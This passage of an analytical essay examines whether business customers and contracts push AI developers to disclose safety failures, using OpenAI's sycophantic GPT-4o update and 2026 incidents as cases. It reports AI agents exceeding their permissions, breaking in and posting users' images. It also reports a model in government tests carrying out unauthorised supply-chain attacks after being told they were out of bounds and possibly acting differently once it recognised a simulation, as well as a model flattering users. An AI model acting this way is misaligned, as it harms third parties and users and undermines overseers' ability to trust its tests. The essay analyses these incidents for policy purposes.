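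This company would want the fault fixed even if it had never heard of misalignment. It would also complain if an agent kept stopping to ask permission, so customers push developers to make agents more persistent as well as more obedient.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing harmful decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

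OpenAI said that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

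This account gives a likely cause, a missing test and a warning that managers overruled, so other developers can learn more from it than from anything OpenAI has published about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also had less to lose by publishing it, since the chance of exposure, q, was already 100%. OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.1 Astra worked much better, and no customer encountered the fault. But the company had no public failure to explain, so it had less reason to publish a detailed account.

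Customers' reactions are also an unreliable guide to danger. Users in the trial had liked the flattering version, and their ratings had helped produce it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 that August, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

### What business customers can demand

Individual users can complain or leave. A business can also ask for evidence before it buys and write further rights into its contract.

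| Instrument | What the customer can get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Written answers about the supplier's controls | Dangers nobody asked about |
| Incident-notice clause | A prompt warning, sometimes within days | Incidents that did not affect the customer |
| Audit right | Access to records, or an independent auditor's report | Unreleased models |
| Indemnity | Payment for specified losses | Losses outside its terms |
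| EU AI Act documentation | A description of the model's abilities and limits | Detailed safety test results |

Many questionnaires use standard lists of questions about matters such as encryption and staff access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a version for AI in 2025. A supplier that answers falsely risks a claim for misrepresentation. But ordinary security questions would not have revealed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. A buyer would have to ask how often the supplier's agents exceed their permissions, and how the supplier knows.

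Incident-notice clauses usually cover the customer's own data. EU data-protection law also requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay. Engadget reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites. If a business customer's data had leaked this way, an incident-notice clause would probably apply. It would not usually require OpenAI to tell its other customers about the attack on Hugging Face.

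A notice sent to many customers is hard to keep secret. If each customer has a 0.1% chance of passing it to a journalist, telling 500 of them gives a 39% chance of a leak, close to the 40% threshold in the earlier example. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. A notice to all of them would almost certainly leak. But contracts can make leaks less likely. One of Anthropic's customer agreements protects any information that a party would reasonably understand to be confidential, which could include an incident notice.

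Audit rights are strongest in finance, where EU law has required banks and insurers since January 2025 to secure broad rights to inspect technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Elsewhere, a customer's rights depend on its bargaining power. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Customers that large could ask to see incident records, whereas a small business generally has to accept standard terms. But SpaceX also develops Grok, so Anthropic would have good reason to refuse its request.

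A developer can have a financial reason to disclose a danger if it has agreed to indemnify its customers for their losses. Suppose a fault will cost each of 1,000 customers $100,000, and a warning would let 90% of them avoid the loss but cost the developer $50 million in sales. If the indemnity covers up to $10,000 per customer, the warning saves the developer only $9 million in compensation, so staying silent is more profitable. If the indemnity has no cap, the warning saves the developer $90 million, which is more than it loses in sales.

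The uncapped indemnities that Sellers found in Anthropic's prospectus would have this effect only if they cover damage done by its models. AI suppliers' indemnities often cover copyright claims instead, which would give Anthropic no reason to warn customers about a disobedient agent. Anthropic's commercial terms also require customers to indemnify Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas' *Customer Indemnification of Anthropic*, so a customer may have to pay for some claims that arise from its own use. But Anthropic warns investors that its contractual protections may not be enough, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

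Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build their own AI systems on those models. The documentation must enable these companies to understand what the model can and cannot do, and must cover, among other things, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. For the most capable models, developers must also document their evaluation results, but they only have to give those to the EU's AI Office if it asks, not to customers. A business that only uses a finished product such as ChatGPT has no right to the documentation.

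### Did buyers react to the 2026 incidents?

No business is known to have changed its supplier or contract terms because of the 2026 incidents. Contracts are rarely public, so some may have done so privately, and many buyers would wait until renewal. Buyers also had few obvious alternatives, because the four largest American developers had all reported break-ins by their own agents.

Anthropic's sales do not suggest a large loss of customers. It announced its break-ins on July 30, and its revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. That was slow growth for Anthropic, but thezvi attributes it to disappointing models, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year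 earlier now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left. A few hundred departures could easily go unnoticed in that average, which includes only two months after the announcement.

IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists lost customers among the possible results if it fails to prevent harmful use of its models. But in the one visible reaction to GPT-6.1 Astra, users objected to OpenAI withholding a model that had failed its safety tests. Jackson writes that they promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay, though online promises are weak evidence of what businesses do.

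### What customers have little reason to ask about

Customers put the most pressure on developers over failures that are frequent, visible and harm the customers themselves. This pressure can miss a lot, as shown by the test results for GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale when OpenAI shelved its successor. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers use agents for similar work, so they would probably notice the improvement.

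The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, compared the same two models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued attacking after AISI told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

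AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often customers' agents will attack anyone. But the two sets of tests suggest that a model can improve at the work its customers see while becoming more dangerous to others. Most victims of a supply-chain attack would have no contract with OpenAI and so no right to an incident notice or an audit. If victims could trace the damage to the customer whose agent caused it, they might sue that customer, which gives customers some reason to ask about such attacks.

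Customers have even less reason to ask whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Suppose a biotechnology company sends a model 100,000 requests a month, and a filter against biological weapons wrongly blocks 1% of them. If each blocked request wastes $20 of a scientist's time, the filter costs the company $240,000 a year. Suppose removing the filter for everyone would add a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack causing $100 billion in damage, an expected cost of $10 million a year. If the company would bear a millionth of that damage, its own expected loss is $10 a year. Each of twenty such companies would therefore be better off without the filter, even though their combined savings of $4.8 million a year would be less than the $10 million in expected harm it prevents.

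Developers evidently know that customers dislike refusals. OpenAI advertised that GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests and also responded more safely to harmful ones, so better training can sometimes satisfy both customers and the public. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small group of approved users, according to the system card passages quoted by thezvi. That restriction protects outsiders but denies the same freedom to other customers who would like it. Government buyers do not always press for caution either. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when Anthropic refused to remove limits on military use.

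Rare failures are a further problem because customers may never see them. If a fault occurs once in 10 million tasks, a company that gives an agent 10,000 tasks a month would encounter it about once in 83 years on average. A developer whose agents handle 10 million tasks a week would average one case a week, but would detect it only if its monitoring could recognise the fault.

A danger to outsiders can become a customer's problem if it interrupts the service. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, and that Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. The government later lifted the restrictions. According to The New Republic, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may discover a model's abilities only after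 release and have to withdraw or retrain it. A business that depends on one model therefore has a reason to ask whether it is dangerous enough for a government or the developer to withdraw it. But the business could also protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, which may be cheaper than investigating the danger and would reveal no evidence of it.
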